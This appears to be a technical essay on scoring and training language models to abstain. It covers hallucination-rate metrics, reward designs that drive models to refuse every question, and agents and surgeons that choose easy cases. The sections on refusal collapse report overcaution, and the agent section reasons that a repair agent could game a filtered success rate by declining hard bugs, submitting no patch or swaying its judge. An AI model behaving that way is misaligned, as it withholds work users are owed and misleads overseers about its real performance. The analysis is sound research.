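This is Chow's scoring with a penalty of 1 and a fixed denominator. It runs from −100 to 100, and a model should answer when it is more than 50% confident. The *hallucination rate* is

incorrect/(partially correct + incorrect + not attempted).

Its denominator is the number of questions that the model did not answer correctly, which gets smaller as the model gets more questions right. Consider two models with no partially correct answers:

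| | Right | Wrong | Abstained | Hallucination rate | Index |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model A | 50 | 25 | 25 | 50% | 25 |
| Model B | 75 | 20 | 5 | 80% | 55 |

Model B has more right answers and fewer wrong ones than Model A, but its hallucination rate is 30 percentage points higher. Model B guessed on 20 of the 25 questions it missed, while Model A guessed on 25 of the 50 it missed.

The hallucination rate is useful because it measures how often a model guesses when it can't give the correct answer. Jackson and colleagues suggest that a model with little knowledge but a low rate may suit a system that can search for missing facts. The rate is easy to mistake for the share of a model's answers that are false. The news article *Independent AI testing authority turns from saturated knowledge benchmarks* describes it as wrong answers divided by total answers, and gives Gemini 3 Pro an accuracy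 of 54% and a hallucination rate of 88%. Under that definition the two figures couldn't both be true, because a model that answers 54% of all questions correctly can't be wrong in 88% of its answers.

The rate would be a worse target than accuracy on attempted questions. Model A could lower its rate from 50% to 33% by declining 25 questions it would have answered correctly. If it instead learned the answers to 20 questions it had declined, its rate would rise to 83%. A model that answers everything scores 100% whether it gets 1 question wrong or 99, and a model that answers nothing scores 0%.

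Dinkelbach's method again gives the implied charge. If *m* is the lowest achievable rate, minimising the rate is the same as minimising

wrong + *m* × right.

Right answers therefore count against the model, though less than wrong ones. In the 100-question example, the rate is about 0.2% if the model answers the first 20 questions, 25% if it answers 70, and 100% if it answers all 100.

### Rates and scores of leading models

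The index equals accuracy minus the percentage of questions answered wrongly, so any two of the published figures determine the rest. In the table, the numbers of wrong answers and the figures marked "about" come from this calculation.

| Model | Results from | Accuracy | Hallucination rate | Wrong per 100 questions | Index |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 4.1 Opus | November 2025 | 36% | about 49% | 31 | 4.8 |
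| Grok 4 | November 2025 | 39% | 64% | 39 | about 0 |
| GPT-5 (high) | November 2025 | 39% | 81% | 49 | about −10 |
| Claude Fable 5 | September 2026 | 65.4% | 63.6% | 22.0 | about 43 |
| Claude Fable 5.1 | September 2026 | 67.2% | 72.6% | 23.8 | about 43 |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | December 2026 | 79% | about 57% | 12 | 67 |

The first three rows come from Jackson and colleagues, the next two from Artificial Analysis (2026) and the last from Artificial Analysis' *AA-Omniscience v1.1*. The last row isn't directly comparable with the others because version 1.1 dropped questions that had become too easy, which lowered most models' scores.

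Grok 4 and Claude Fable 5 have almost the same hallucination rate, but Grok 4 gave nearly twice as many wrong answers. Between Fable 5 and Fable 5.1, the rate rose by nine points while the index stayed level, because the newer model gave 1.8 more right answers and 1.8 more wrong answers per 100 questions. About 3.5 of the nine points would have occurred without the extra wrong answers, because the extra right answers shrank the rate's denominator.

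A falling rate can reflect a real improvement. Artificial Analysis (2026) measured a rate of 92% for GPT-5.6 Sol and 51% for the later GPT-6 Astra, both at maximum effort, with no loss of accuracy. If accuracy doesn't fall, a lower rate must mean fewer wrong answers.

The models with the lowest rates often don't lead the index. In early September 2026, Artificial Analysis listed the tiny MiniCPM5-1B with the lowest rate, 1%, while GPT-6 Astra led the index with 44. By December, two versions of Google's Gemini 4 had the lowest rates, at 4% each, followed by the small LFM3-1.7B at 8%. Different effort settings of Fable 5.2 held the top three places on the index.

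A model that always abstains scores 0 on the index, which would have placed it fourth of the 36 models tested at launch. Jackson and colleagues call this a limitation, though a rare one in practice, since the most cautious model attempted 42% of the questions and the next most cautious 65%. But the ranking follows from the penalty, because if a wrong answer does as much harm as a right one does good, using a model that gives more wrong answers than right ones is worse than using no model.

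The hallucination rate also counts towards a more prominent score. Raschka's *AA Intelligence Index* reports that version 5.0 of Artificial Analysis' overall ranking gives AA-Omniscience accuracy a weight of 10% and the non-hallucination rate, which is 100% minus the hallucination rate, a weight of 5%. If the ranking simply adds the two weighted parts, a model with 79 right answers, 12 wrong ones and 9 abstentions, roughly like Fable 5.2, would get 7.90 + 2.14 = 10.04 points from them. If the model then learned the answer to one of the 9 questions it had declined, its accuracy would rise to 80% and its hallucination rate from 57% to 60%, so the total would fall to 10.00. Replacing one of the original 12 wrong answers with an abstention would raise the total from 10.04 to 10.28, which is more than the 10.25 it would reach if the model gave the right answer instead.

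## Training models to abstain, and why some end by refusing everything

A score that penalises wrong answers but not abstentions removes the perverse optimum of accuracy on attempted questions, because the best policy then follows Chow's rule. But reinforcement learning may not reach that policy, because it changes a model in small steps towards whatever earned more reward than the alternatives it tried. Under this score, those steps sometimes produce a model that refuses every question, including ones it could answer correctly.

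### Rewards of 1, 0 and −1

*TruthRL* (Wei, Yang and colleagues, 2025) used this score with a penalty of 1 as the reward for GRPO. It trained two small models on CRAG, a set of factual questions, and compared the results with those from a two-valued reward that counts abstentions as wrong answers. The table shows how Llama-3.1-8B did on CRAG when it could read retrieved documents.

| Reward | Right | Wrong | Abstained | Right minus wrong |
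|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (original model) | 48.8% | 43.5% | 7.7% | 5.3 |
| Two-valued | 60.3% | 39.5% | 0.2% | 20.8 |
| Three-valued | 56.6% | 19.4% | 24.0% | 37.2 |

Per 100 questions, the three-valued reward led to 3.7 fewer right answers and 20.1 fewer wrong ones than the two-valued reward. When the model had no retrieved documents, training with the three-valued reward reduced its wrong answers from 44.5% to 16.3% and its right answers from 40.1% to 38.7%. On a set of hard questions that almost no method could answer, the model trained this way also abstained 84.5% of the time, whereas the model trained with the two-valued reward got nearly all of them wrong.

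GRPO compares answers within a group, so the two-valued reward provides no training signal when a group contains only wrong answers and abstentions, which all get the same score. In such a group, the three-valued reward scores abstentions above the average. More generally, it scores an abstention above average whenever wrong answers outnumber right ones in the group, which matches Chow's threshold of 50%.

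Wei and colleagues also varied the reward for abstaining. With rewards of −0.5, 0 and 0.5, a model should answer when its chance of being right exceeds 25%, 50% and 75% respectively. The trained models abstained on 15.4%, 24.0% and 33.7% of questions. The model trained with a reward of 0 had the best score for right minus wrong answers, as expected, because its training optimised that score.

### Higher penalties

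After finding that leading models largely ignore a stated penalty, Mohamadi and colleagues put the penalty into training instead, a method they call Reinforced Hesitation. In their main test, they trained Qwen3-1.7B separately with each of six penalties on logic puzzles about islanders who either always lie or always tell the truth.

| Penalty in training | Behaviour after training |
|---|---|
| 0 | About 15% wrong, almost no abstentions |
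| 1, 2 or 5 | Under 2% wrong; abstains on about 5–10% of easy puzzles and 60–95% of hard ones |
| 10 | Under 1% wrong; abstains on about 10% of easy puzzles and over 95% of hard ones |
| 20 | Abstains on everything |

The run with a penalty of 10 nearly ended the same way as the run with a penalty of 20. Around step 80, the model was abstaining on 97% of the easy puzzles, and this rate didn't fall back to 10% until about step 300.

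Even with a penalty of 20, which calls for more than 95% confidence, such a small model could do better than refusing everything. When Mohamadi and colleagues scored the model trained with a penalty of 10 as if the penalty were 20, it averaged 0.56 points per puzzle, while refusing everything earns 0. The same starting model could therefore reach a much better policy, but training with a penalty of 20 did not produce it.

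The method worked more smoothly on MATH, a set of competition problems, with the larger Qwen3.5-4B. Raising the penalty from 0 to 10 reduced wrong answers from 11.4% to 2.75% and raised abstentions from almost none to 34%. With a 10-point penalty for each wrong answer, the model trained with that penalty averages about 0.35 points per problem, while the model trained without one averages about −0.25.

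Mohamadi and colleagues also tried to train one model for all penalties by stating a random penalty in each prompt. Its abstention rate varied by only 8 percentage points across penalties, compared with 34 points across the separately trained models. They then combined the separate models, querying the most cautious one first and passing each question a model abstained on to a less cautious one. On MATH, this gave 90.0% correct answers with an average of 1.6 queries per problem, while a majority vote over 16 answers from the model trained without a penalty gave 91.1%.

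### Groups of wrong answers and abstentions

Even a penalty of 1 can make a model lose many of its right answers. In *KARL*, Gao, Huang and colleagues (2026) trained Llama-3.1-8B on NaturalQuestions, a collection of questions people typed into Google. The last row of the table shows their own method.

| Reward | Right | Abstained | Wrong | Score, penalty 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (original model) | 38.7% | 6.0% | 55.3% | −16.6 |
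| Two-valued | 56.3% | 0.0% | 43.7% | 12.6 |
| Three-valued | 34.9% | 53.6% | 11.5% | 23.4 |
| KARL | 42.7% | 40.6% | 16.7% | 26.0 |

After training with the three-valued reward, the model gave fewer right answers than before. Training with the two-valued reward showed that it could have learned to give many more. When Gao and colleagues used a smaller batch of 64, the model trained with the three-valued reward quickly began abstaining on every question, and learning stopped.

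They trace the problem to groups that contain only wrong answers and abstentions. Early in training, these are the most common groups that mix abstentions with other responses. Suppose a group of eight has seven wrong answers and one abstention. The average reward is −0.875, so the abstention is 0.875 above average and each wrong answer is 0.125 below. GRPO divides these differences by the group's standard deviation, 0.33, which gives +2.65 for the abstention and −0.38 for each wrong answer.

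Because of that division, lowering the reward for abstaining doesn't help in these groups as long as abstaining still gets a higher reward than a wrong answer. If the designer lowered the reward from 0 to −0.9, the abstention would still get +2.65.

Abstaining is the right response to a question the model always gets wrong. But the updates change the whole model, so it also starts abstaining on questions it could answer or could have learned to answer. Eventually many groups contain only abstentions. The rewards within each of these groups are equal, so GRPO learns nothing from them, and the model no longer tries the answers that might have earned a higher reward.

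### Rewards that depend on the group

KARL uses the group of responses to a question to judge whether the model can answer it. If at least one answer is correct, correct answers get a reward of 1, while wrong answers and abstentions get −1. If no answer is correct, abstentions get 1 and wrong answers get −1.

Training with this reward alone still produced an overcautious model, which answered 36.0% of questions correctly and abstained on 50.0%. Gao and colleagues therefore train in two stages. In the first, half of the questions use the two-valued reward, which doesn't encourage abstaining when every attempt fails. The other half use the KARL reward, so that the model retains the ability to abstain. The second stage uses the KARL reward for every question and turns many of the remaining errors into abstentions. The model got 50.6% of questions right and 31.4% wrong after the first stage,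 and 42.7% right and 16.7% wrong after the second.

When the first stage used only the two-valued reward, the model stopped abstaining and never resumed, because the second stage had no abstentions to reward. Training can only reinforce behaviour that the model still produces, so it is hard to move a model away from either refusing everything or answering everything.

Whether KARL is better than the plain three-valued reward depends on how heavily errors are penalized. Suppose a right answer earns 1 point and an abstention earns 0. On NaturalQuestions, Llama trained with KARL gave 7.8 more right answers and 5.2 more wrong ones per 100 questions than Llama trained with the three-valued reward, so it scores higher if the penalty for a wrong answer is below 1.5 points. With Qwen2.5-7B, the three-valued reward gave 11.9% right answers, 5.1% wrong answers and 83.0% abstentions, while KARL gave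 26.3% right and 24.2% wrong. At a penalty of 1, the three-valued reward's model scores 6.8 per 100 questions and KARL's scores 2.1. Gao and colleagues rank KARL far ahead because they use a different measure, under which a model that always abstains scores zero and a model that always answers scores its accuracy.

The KARL reward may encourage models to answer too often because a single lucky success marks a question as answerable. A model with a 10% chance of being right on each attempt has a 57% chance of at least one right answer in a group of eight attempts.

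Pan, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *TIAR*, use the group more gradually. They keep the three-valued reward and calculate *p*, the share of attempted answers in the group that are right. After GRPO has normalised the rewards, they add 1 − 2*p* to each abstention's normalised reward. This term is 1 if every attempt was wrong, 0 if half were right, and −1 if all were right. They add it after normalisation because changing the reward itself would also alter the group's average and weaken the signal from rare right answers. When they tried changing the reward itself, average accuracy fell by 0.76 points.

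The gains were small. Pan and colleagues tested the method on AbstentionBench, which mixes questions a model should decline with ones it should answer. TIAR abstained more accurately than the three-valued reward on 17 of 31 datasets and answered more accurately on 11 of 24. These results come from a single run of 20 steps, so they are weak evidence of an improvement. The adjustment also doesn't remove the pressure that Gao and colleagues identified. In a group with only wrong answers and abstentions, *p* is zero, and TIAR further strengthens the incentive to abstain.

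### How the collapse happens

Che, Yuan and colleagues (2026), in *Abstention as an Action Can Kill Both the Reward Gradient*, worked out mathematically how a penalised score can lead to near-total refusal. In the models they analysed, a collapse requires all of these conditions:

- Answering every question loses points on average.
- The model decides whether to answer using a signal shared between questions, so learning to refuse one makes it more likely to refuse others.
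- The model can choose to abstain during training.

The earlier example with 100 questions meets the first condition when the penalty is 9, since answering everything scores −242. Suppose a single adjustable number *v* sets the probability *a* of answering for all 100 questions, with *a* = 1/(1 + e^−*v*). For a question on which answering earns *m* points on average, a small increase in *v* changes the expected score at the rate

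*a*(1 − *a*)*m*.

The average of *m* over all the questions is −2.42, so training lowers *v*. This also makes the model less likely to answer the 20 easy questions, even though *m* is 0.9 for each of them. If every question had its own *v*, training would raise it for the easy questions and lower it for the others, and the model would end up nearly following Chow's rule.

Developers often add a second term to the objective that penalises the model for moving away from its original behaviour. The usual measure is the KL divergence, which compares the probabilities that the new and original models give to each response. If *v*₀ is the original value of *v* and *β* is the weight of this term, the combined rate becomes

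*a*(1 − *a*)[*m* − *β*(*v* − *v*₀)].

The pull back towards the original model has the same factor, *a*(1 − *a*), as the reward signal. This factor is 0.25 when the model answers half the time and about 0.0001 when it answers one time in 10,000, so both weaken as the model answers less often. With *β* = 0.01, they balance only when *v* is 242 below its starting point, where the probability of answering is practically zero.

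Average reward rises from −2.42 towards 0 during training, quickly at first and then more slowly, which looks like ordinary improvement. A developer has to track coverage as well to see that the model is refusing more questions.

Che and colleagues show that a bonus for varied behaviour, another common safeguard, fades in the same way. Reversing the KL divergence would help, because the reversed divergence grows without limit as the probability of answering approaches zero.

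A real model can recover because it can partly tell easy questions from hard ones. A growing share of the few questions it still answers are easy, until answering earns more reward on average than abstaining and the model begins to answer more often. But with so few answers to learn from, this can take an extremely long time.

### The collapse in language models

Che and colleagues tested the theory on Qwen2.5-1.5B with a mix of easy and hard trivia questions, chosen so that answering every question would lose points. The model's first token was either a signal to answer or a refusal, so the researchers could read off the exact probability that it would answer.

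The researchers then tested the model on 500 easy questions they had kept out of training. In all three runs, the median probability of answering fell from 1.000 to at most 0.008 within ten training steps, and to at most 0.00002 by step 8,000. The model hadn't lost the knowledge in any of them, because it still got 94–97% of these questions right when the researchers forced it to answer.

The control removed the reward signal from the hard questions and changed nothing else. The median probability of answering the easy questions stayed at 1.000 in all three runs. The penalties on hard questions had therefore made the model stop answering easy ones. At the end of the collapsed run, the reward gradient was zero and the pull towards the original model was below 2 × 10⁻¹⁰. At the same step, the control's reward gradient was still 108.

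A single run with the larger Qwen2.5-7B collapsed just as fast, although this model was more cautious at first, answering only 51% of the questions it could answer. Its probability of answering stayed near 0.0001 for roughly 6,000 steps. Between steps 6,300 and 7,900, it recovered to a median of 1.0, but the mean was only 0.65, so the model still refused many questions it could answer. In the matching control, this probability rose to 0.93 within ten steps and then to nearly 1.

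### How GRPO can turn any penalty into 1

GRPO's normalisation causes a separate problem once a model rarely answers. Suppose a group of *G* responses contains one answer, with reward *r*, and *G* − 1 abstentions with reward 0. The average is *r*/*G* and the standard deviation is |*r*|√(*G* − 1)/*G*. The normalised result for the answer is therefore

(*r* − *r*/*G*) ÷ (|*r*|√(*G* − 1)/*G*) = ±√(*G* − 1),

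with a plus sign for a right answer and a minus sign for a wrong one. In a group of eight, this is +2.65 or −2.65, whether the designer set the penalty at 1, 9 or 100. The model learns as if the penalty were 1, so the threshold for answering drops to 50%.

In the 100-question example with a penalty of 9, GRPO would then push the model to answer the middle 50 questions, which it should leave unanswered because its chance of being right is only 80%. This happens only while the model answers a question less than about once per group. Above that rate, some groups contain several answers, and the real penalty pushes the rate back down. The model can therefore settle at an answer rate on these questions that depends on the group size rather than on the penalty.

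Some training systems discard groups in which every reward is equal and sample replacements. Che and colleagues prove that this doesn't change the expected effect of the reward per sampled response, so it can't prevent a collapse. Their experiments on full language models used a method that doesn't divide by the standard deviation, so GRPO's normalisation didn't cause the collapse they observed.

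### Why TruthRL avoided the collapse

Che and colleagues see no contradiction between their results and TruthRL's success. TruthRL uses a penalty of 1, which GRPO's normalisation can't distort. They also suggest that answering everything may not have lost points on TruthRL's training data, especially when the model could read retrieved documents. The figures support this for Llama, which scored 5.3 points with retrieval before training. They add that a rising reward doesn't rule out a collapse, but TruthRL's final accuracy of 56.6% does.

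The other experiments mostly fit this account. Llama scored −16.6 before training on NaturalQuestions, where the three-valued reward made it answer fewer questions correctly. KARL's first stage raised accuracy above 50%, so answering every question no longer lost points when the second stage began. On the logic puzzles, the model trained without a penalty would score about 0.04 per puzzle at a penalty of 5, −0.76 at 10 and −2.36 at 20. Training went smoothly with penalties up to 5, faltered at 10 and collapsed at 20.

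But the first condition doesn't guarantee a collapse. Without retrieval, Qwen2.5-7B scored −17.4 on CRAG before training, yet after TruthRL it answered 24.9% of questions correctly and 8.7% incorrectly, and abstained on 66.4%. The condition is also common on hard questions, as the many negative scores on AA-Omniscience show.

### Reporting confidence instead of abstaining

Che and colleagues propose that the model answer every question during training and learn to report its confidence separately. The developer applies a confidence threshold only when the model is in use, withholding answers that fall below it. The same trained model can then be used with any penalty for wrong answers.

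The reward for the model's reported confidence has to be highest, on average, when the report matches the true probability that the answer is right. A score with this property is called a *proper scoring rule*. A common one is the Brier score, which gives a penalty of (*c* − *y*)² for a reported confidence *c*, where *y* is 1 if the answer is right and 0 if it is wrong. If an answer has an 80% chance of being right, the average penalty is 0.16 for a report of 0.8, 0.20 for a report of 1, and 0.25 for a report of 0.5. The signal that corrects a false report shrinks only as the report approaches the true probability, so learning does not stall at a false report.

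The Brier score has a perverse optimum of its own if it is the whole reward. An answer that is certain to be wrong, reported with zero confidence, costs nothing. Damani, Puri and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Binary Rewards*, trained a model this way and its accuracy fell to zero, because it learned to give empty or trivial answers with no confidence. Their own method, RLCR, adds 1 point for a right answer. If the answer has probability *q* of being right and the model reports *q* honestly, the expected reward is

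*q* − *q*(1 − *q*) = *q*²,

so a better answer always earns more.

The logarithmic score is a proper scoring rule, but it can favor deliberately wrong answers. Its penalty is −log *c* for a right answer given with confidence *c* and −log(1 − *c*) for a wrong one, and either can grow without limit. Even with the extra point for being right, a model that honestly reports a 30% chance of success gets an average reward of −0.31, less than the 0 it would get for a deliberately wrong answer with zero confidence. In a small guessing game, a model trained on this reward nearly always gave an invalid answer. On ordinary questions, training with it didn't collapse, and accuracy was 59.5%, compared with 62.1% with the Brier score.

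Damani and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-7B on HotpotQA, whose questions each require facts from two paragraphs. They removed one or both paragraphs from two thirds of the training questions. The table compares RLCR with a reward for correctness alone. Calibration error is the average gap between the model's reported confidence and its accuracy.

| Reward | HotpotQA accuracy | HotpotQA calibration error | Accuracy on six other datasets | Calibration error on six other datasets |
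|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (original model) | 39.7% | 0.53 | 53.3% | 0.40 |
| Correctness | 63.0% | 0.37 | 53.9% | 0.46 |
| RLCR | 62.1% | 0.03 | 56.2% | 0.21 |

RLCR made the model's reported confidence much more accurate, with almost no loss of right answers. But on unfamiliar questions the reported confidence was still off by an average of 21 percentage points, which is a large error for a developer who wants to withhold every answer below 90% confidence.

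Che and colleagues argue that a right answer should earn more than 1 point. With exactly 1 point, the expected reward *q*² is flat at *q* = 0, so a model that is always wrong gets almost no signal to improve. They used 2 points, which makes the expected reward *q* + *q*². They also warn against bringing the threshold back into training. In a simulation, they gave every confidence below the threshold the same score, which removed the learning signal there and made the model's decisions worse.

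On the mixture that had made Qwen2.5-1.5B stop answering, the new reward raised coverage from 47% to about 80% and accuracy from 43% to 69%. The 7B model ended with 98% coverage and 94% accuracy in a single run. The confidence score came from a small added component that read the model's internal state, not from a number the model wrote. All the models belonged to one family and answered short trivia questions, so the new reward still needs testing on written confidence reports and longer tasks.

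When a penalised reward trains successfully, it can also work better than a confidence report. On MATH, Mohamadi and colleagues compared their Reinforced Hesitation models with an RLCR-style model that abstained below a confidence threshold. The two approaches did equally well when errors carried no penalty, but Reinforced Hesitation scored higher when they did, especially when the penalty was large. High penalties put the threshold close to 100%, where a small error in the reported confidence can change whether the model answers.

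## Success rates of agents that may decline tasks

An agent that repairs software can decline a whole task, just as a model can decline a question. Declining may save time, because someone usually has to check an agent's work. A person or another agent may do the declined task instead. A success rate over attempted tasks doesn't measure the time spent checking or what happens to the declined tasks.

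### Google's repair agent

*Abstain and Validate* (Cambronero, Tufano and colleagues, 2026) studies an agent at Google that receives a bug report, searches and edits the code, runs tests and submits a patch. Developers must review each patch, so bad patches waste their time and make them trust the tool less. Cambronero and colleagues added two filters to reduce this waste.

The first filter screens bugs before the agent starts. A language model reads each bug's title and description and estimates the probability that the agent will fix it. If the estimate is below 0.5, the agent doesn't attempt the bug. The model's prompt lists five signs of a suitable bug, such as a clear description and a small, localised fix. The second filter screens finished patches. It runs tests, then a model writes a specification for a correct fix and judges the patch against it.

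The filters were tested on 174 bugs that people had reported and developers had already fixed. The agent made 20 attempts at each bug, and an attempt succeeded if its patch passed a test hidden from the agent. The *filtered success rate* is the chance that a patch succeeds, averaged over only the bugs with at least one patch that got past the filters. Multiplying this rate by the number of those bugs gives the expected number of fixes if developers review one patch per bug.

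| Filters | Bugs left | Success rate | Expected fixes | Expected failures |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 174 | 0.11 | 20 | 154 |
| Bug screening | 39 | 0.21 | 8 | 31 |
| Bug screening and loose patch filter | 33 | 0.29 | 10 | 23 |
| Bug screening and stricter patch filter | 25 | 0.35 | 9 | 16 |
| Bug screening and strictest patch filter | 12 | 0.53 | 6 | 6 |

The strictest setting has nearly five times the success rate of the unfiltered agent but yields about a third as many fixes. At its success rate of 0.53, it would have to cover about 37 bugs to match the unfiltered agent's 20 fixes, but it covers only 12. The loose patch filter yields more fixes than bug screening alone because it can choose among up to 20 patches for each bug.

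Part of the gain comes from skipping bugs that the agent cannot fix. The agent fixed 47 of the 174 bugs at least once in 20 attempts. A perfect screen would keep only those 47, which would raise the single-attempt success rate to about 0.42 without losing any fixes. The actual screen kept only about 17 of the 47, along with about 21 bugs that the agent never fixed.

The patch filter also rejects some correct patches. Patches that had passed basic tests had a success rate of 0.14, and the strictest version of the filter, used on its own, raised this to 0.29. But it lowered the overall share of bugs resolved at the first attempt by 7 percentage points. Even the loosest version would accept a randomly chosen correct patch only 54% of the time, averaged over bugs.

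The unfiltered rate of 0.11 comes from a selected set of bugs, since Cambronero and colleagues left out bugs with screenshots, bugs without a suitable test, and bugs whose known fix ran to 150 lines or more. Passing the test also doesn't guarantee a correct fix. In an earlier study of the same agent, *Evaluating Agent-based Program Repair at Google* (Rondon, Wei and colleagues, 2025), the agent produced a patch that passed the tests for 25.6% of 78 human-reported bugs, but a patch equivalent to the developers' own fix for only 17.9%.

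### When declining saves more than it costs

Whether a filter is worthwhile depends on how much a review costs compared with the value of a fix. Suppose a fix is worth 1 and each review costs *c*. The value of a setting is then

expected fixes − *c* × patches reviewed,

which is a fixed-charge objective. The table's figures imply the following choices:

| Cost of a review, as a share of a fix's value | Best setting |
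|---|---|
| Below about 7% | No filters |
| About 7–10% | Bug screening and loose patch filter |
| About 10–18% | Bug screening and stricter patch filter |
| About 18–53% | Bug screening and strictest patch filter |
| Above 53% | Show no patches |

Bug screening alone is never the best setting here, because adding the loose patch filter gives more fixes with fewer reviews. The calculation leaves out computing costs, which favour screening because the agent does no work on a declined bug. It also leaves out any harm from bad patches that reviewers accept.

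A team that has little time for reviews can therefore reasonably accept 6 fixes from 12 reviews instead of 20 fixes from 174. Developers can still fix the declined bugs themselves, as they would have without the agent.

When reviewing a patch takes little time, looking at more patches can be better than filtering them. Cambronero and colleagues also tested the patch filter on 50 bugs found by automated checkers, whose reports come with a test that reproduces the bug. Among patches that passed this test, a single patch had a 50% chance of being acceptable, and the strictest filter raised this to 62%. But without the filter, a developer who looked at four patches had a 74% chance of finding an acceptable one, which was higher than with the filter.

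### If the agent chooses which bugs to attempt

In the Google study, people set the thresholds, and a separate model screened the bugs. Cambronero and colleagues chose the 0.5 threshold using other bugs, to balance the share of accepted bugs that the agent could fix against the share of fixable bugs that the screening rejected. They used the filtered success rate to measure the result, but the repair agent wasn't trained to raise it.

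Suppose instead that the agent chose its own bugs and its reward was the filtered success rate. By the averaging rule, an agent with a rate of 0.53 would decline any bug it had less than a 53% chance of fixing. If it could fix even one particular bug with certainty, the implied penalty for each review would be the full value of a fix, regardless of the review's actual burden on the developers.

Keeping the screening threshold constant wouldn't fully prevent this, because the agent could still decline a bug by submitting no patch. A bug with no surviving patch drops out of the filtered rate. In the Google study, leaving out attempts that produced no patch raised the rate after bug screening from 0.21 to about 0.24, even though no more bugs were fixed.

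The agent might also learn to influence the patch filter. Cambronero and colleagues suggest that the model judging patches may too readily judge that an attempt succeeded. The held-out test would still catch patches that didn't work, but many real bugs have no such test.

Whether this incentive arises depends on how the reward treats declined tasks. If each task has its own reward, with 1 for success and 0 for failing or declining, the agent gains nothing by declining. If the developer drops declined tasks from the average, training compares each attempt with the average for attempted tasks, so it discourages attempts at tasks with below-average chances of success, as the averaging rule predicts. The same incentive arises if one episode contains a queue of tasks and the reward is the share of attempted tasks that succeeded.

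### Surgeons with published death rates

There is more evidence about people who are judged by success rates and can influence which cases they take. In December 1990, New York State began publishing hospitals' death rates after coronary bypass surgery, an operation that routes blood around blocked heart arteries. It added rates for individual surgeons in 1992, and Pennsylvania began publishing both in November of that year. Most bypass operations are elective, so surgeons can lower their death rates by operating on healthier patients.

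Both states adjusted the rates for how ill the patients were. But doctors can see signs of risk that aren't in the official records, so operating on a difficult patient can still hurt a surgeon's adjusted rate. Surgeons may also fear that a few unlucky deaths will push them to the bottom of the rankings, especially if they perform few operations.

*Is More Information Better?* (Dranove, Kessler and colleagues, 2003) compared changes in New York and Pennsylvania with changes in other states from 1987 to 1994. The study used Medicare records, which cover most older Americans, for about 970,000 bypass patients and 1.77 million heart-attack patients. Heart attacks are emergencies, so hospitals have little control over which of these patients they admit. Many of them are also candidates for bypass surgery, so they are useful for checking whether overall care improved.

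Dranove and colleagues measured illness by each patient's hospital spending in the year before admission. After the states published death rates, this spending fell by about 4–5% relative to other states among bypass patients, but not among heart-attack patients. Surgeons were therefore operating on healthier people, although the population at risk hadn't become healthier.

A heart-attack patient's chance of having bypass surgery within a year rose by 0.6 to 0.9 percentage points, compared with an average of 13.1%. The increase came entirely from patients who hadn't been in hospital during the previous year. The added operations increased the denominator of the death rate, but they were easier cases.

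The table shows the estimated effects on patients in the following year. The ranges come from two assumptions about when the published figures began to affect treatment in New York.

| Patients | Change in deaths (percentage points) | Change in readmissions for heart failure (percentage points) |
|---|---|---|
| Had bypass surgery | −1.0 to −1.2 | +0.1 to +0.3 |
| All heart-attack patients | about +0.45 | about +0.5 |
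| Heart-attack patients in hospital the year before | +0.35 to +0.8 | about +2.1 |

Deaths among all heart-attack patients didn't fall after publication, even though the results for bypass patients alone would suggest that it saved lives. Deaths may have risen slightly, but the evidence for that is weak. The increase in heart failure among sicker patients is much clearer. These patients also became less likely to have angioplasty, another treatment for blocked arteries, and Dranove and colleagues suggest that hospitals had become more cautious about invasive treatment in general.

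Publication made sicker heart-attack patients more likely to receive care at teaching hospitals, which Dranove and colleagues interpret as a sign of better matching between patients and hospitals. Turning a patient away can help if a better hospital takes over, but it can do harm if the patient waits longer or receives a less effective treatment. Dranove and colleagues judged publication to be harmful overall in the short run.

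### The dispute over bypass patients

The findings in *The effects of New York's bypass surgery provider profiling* (Peterson, DeLong and colleagues, 1998) were more favourable. Between 1987 and 1992, deaths within 30 days of bypass surgery fell by 33% among New York's Medicare patients, compared with 19% nationwide. Peterson and colleagues also found no evidence that publishing the profiles had reduced access to surgery. The share of elderly New Yorkers who went out of state for the operation fell from 12.5% to 11.3%, and heart-attack patients in New York became more likely to have a bypass.

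The rise in operations is consistent with Dranove and colleagues' results, because average access can increase while surgeons become more selective about the sickest patients. They also found that deaths fell when they looked only at bypass patients, but they attributed this to the patients being healthier.

The two studies conflict on whether those patients were healthier. Peterson and colleagues report that bypass patients in New York were becoming riskier, while Dranove and colleagues found lower prior hospital spending. The conflict is hard to settle from these results because spending is an indirect measure of illness, and Peterson and colleagues' data end in the year New York first named surgeons.

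Surveys suggest that published rates affect surgeons' choices. In one that Dranove and colleagues cite, 63% of heart surgeons said they accepted only healthier bypass candidates because of the published figures. *Public Reporting in Cardiothoracic Surgery* (Leivaditis, Mulita and colleagues, 2026) describes another, in which surgeons in New York compared two patients with equal operative risk. One needed a bypass, which would count in the published figures, and the other needed an emergency repair of the aorta, which wouldn't. Of the surgeons surveyed, 66% said they would be less likely to operate on the bypass patient.

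Leivaditis and colleagues still conclude that public reporting has modestly improved outcomes overall. *Public reporting of PCI operator outcomes* (Kelham, Wragg and Jones, 2019) also describes the evidence from combined studies as mostly positive, but warns that results vary widely between studies. Public reporting can both improve care and encourage patient selection, for example if hospitals fix poor practices while surgeons avoid difficult patients.

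One response has been to leave some of the highest-risk patients out of the published figures. Leivaditis and colleagues report that doctors became less reluctant to treat heart-attack patients in cardiogenic shock, whose hearts can't pump enough blood, after some authorities excluded these patients from the figures. A surgeon can operate on them without affecting the published rate, but the public loses information about how well hospitals treat them.

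Dranove and colleagues suggest reporting results for everyone with a given illness instead of everyone who has a given operation. A hospital would then still be responsible for a heart-attack patient whom its surgeons declined to treat. They found no reliable sign of patient selection in California and Wisconsin, which reported deaths by illness. This is weak evidence for the remedy, because those states used less detailed records and California's reports took effect only in the last year of the data.

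### Job-training programmes that chose their clients

From the 1980s until 2000, the US government funded training for disadvantaged workers under the Job Training Partnership Act (JTPA). About 620 local agencies ran the programme, and those with good results could earn extra money. One measure of results was the placement rate, the share of participants who had a job when they left the programme. Fewer than 5% of eligible people took part each year, so agencies had wide choice over whom to enrol.

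The placement rate doesn't measure how much the training helped. Suppose training would raise one applicant's chance of finding a job from 80% to 85% and another's from 20% to 45%. An agency with a placement rate of 70% would raise its expected rate by accepting the first and lower it by accepting the second, although the second would gain five times as much from the training.

*Performance Management of U.S. Job Training Programs* (Barnow and Smith, 2004) reviews the evidence that agencies favoured easy clients, a practice known as *cream skimming*. In a study of Tennessee in 1987, 70.7% of participants found jobs, compared with an estimated 61.6% if participants had been chosen at random from those eligible.

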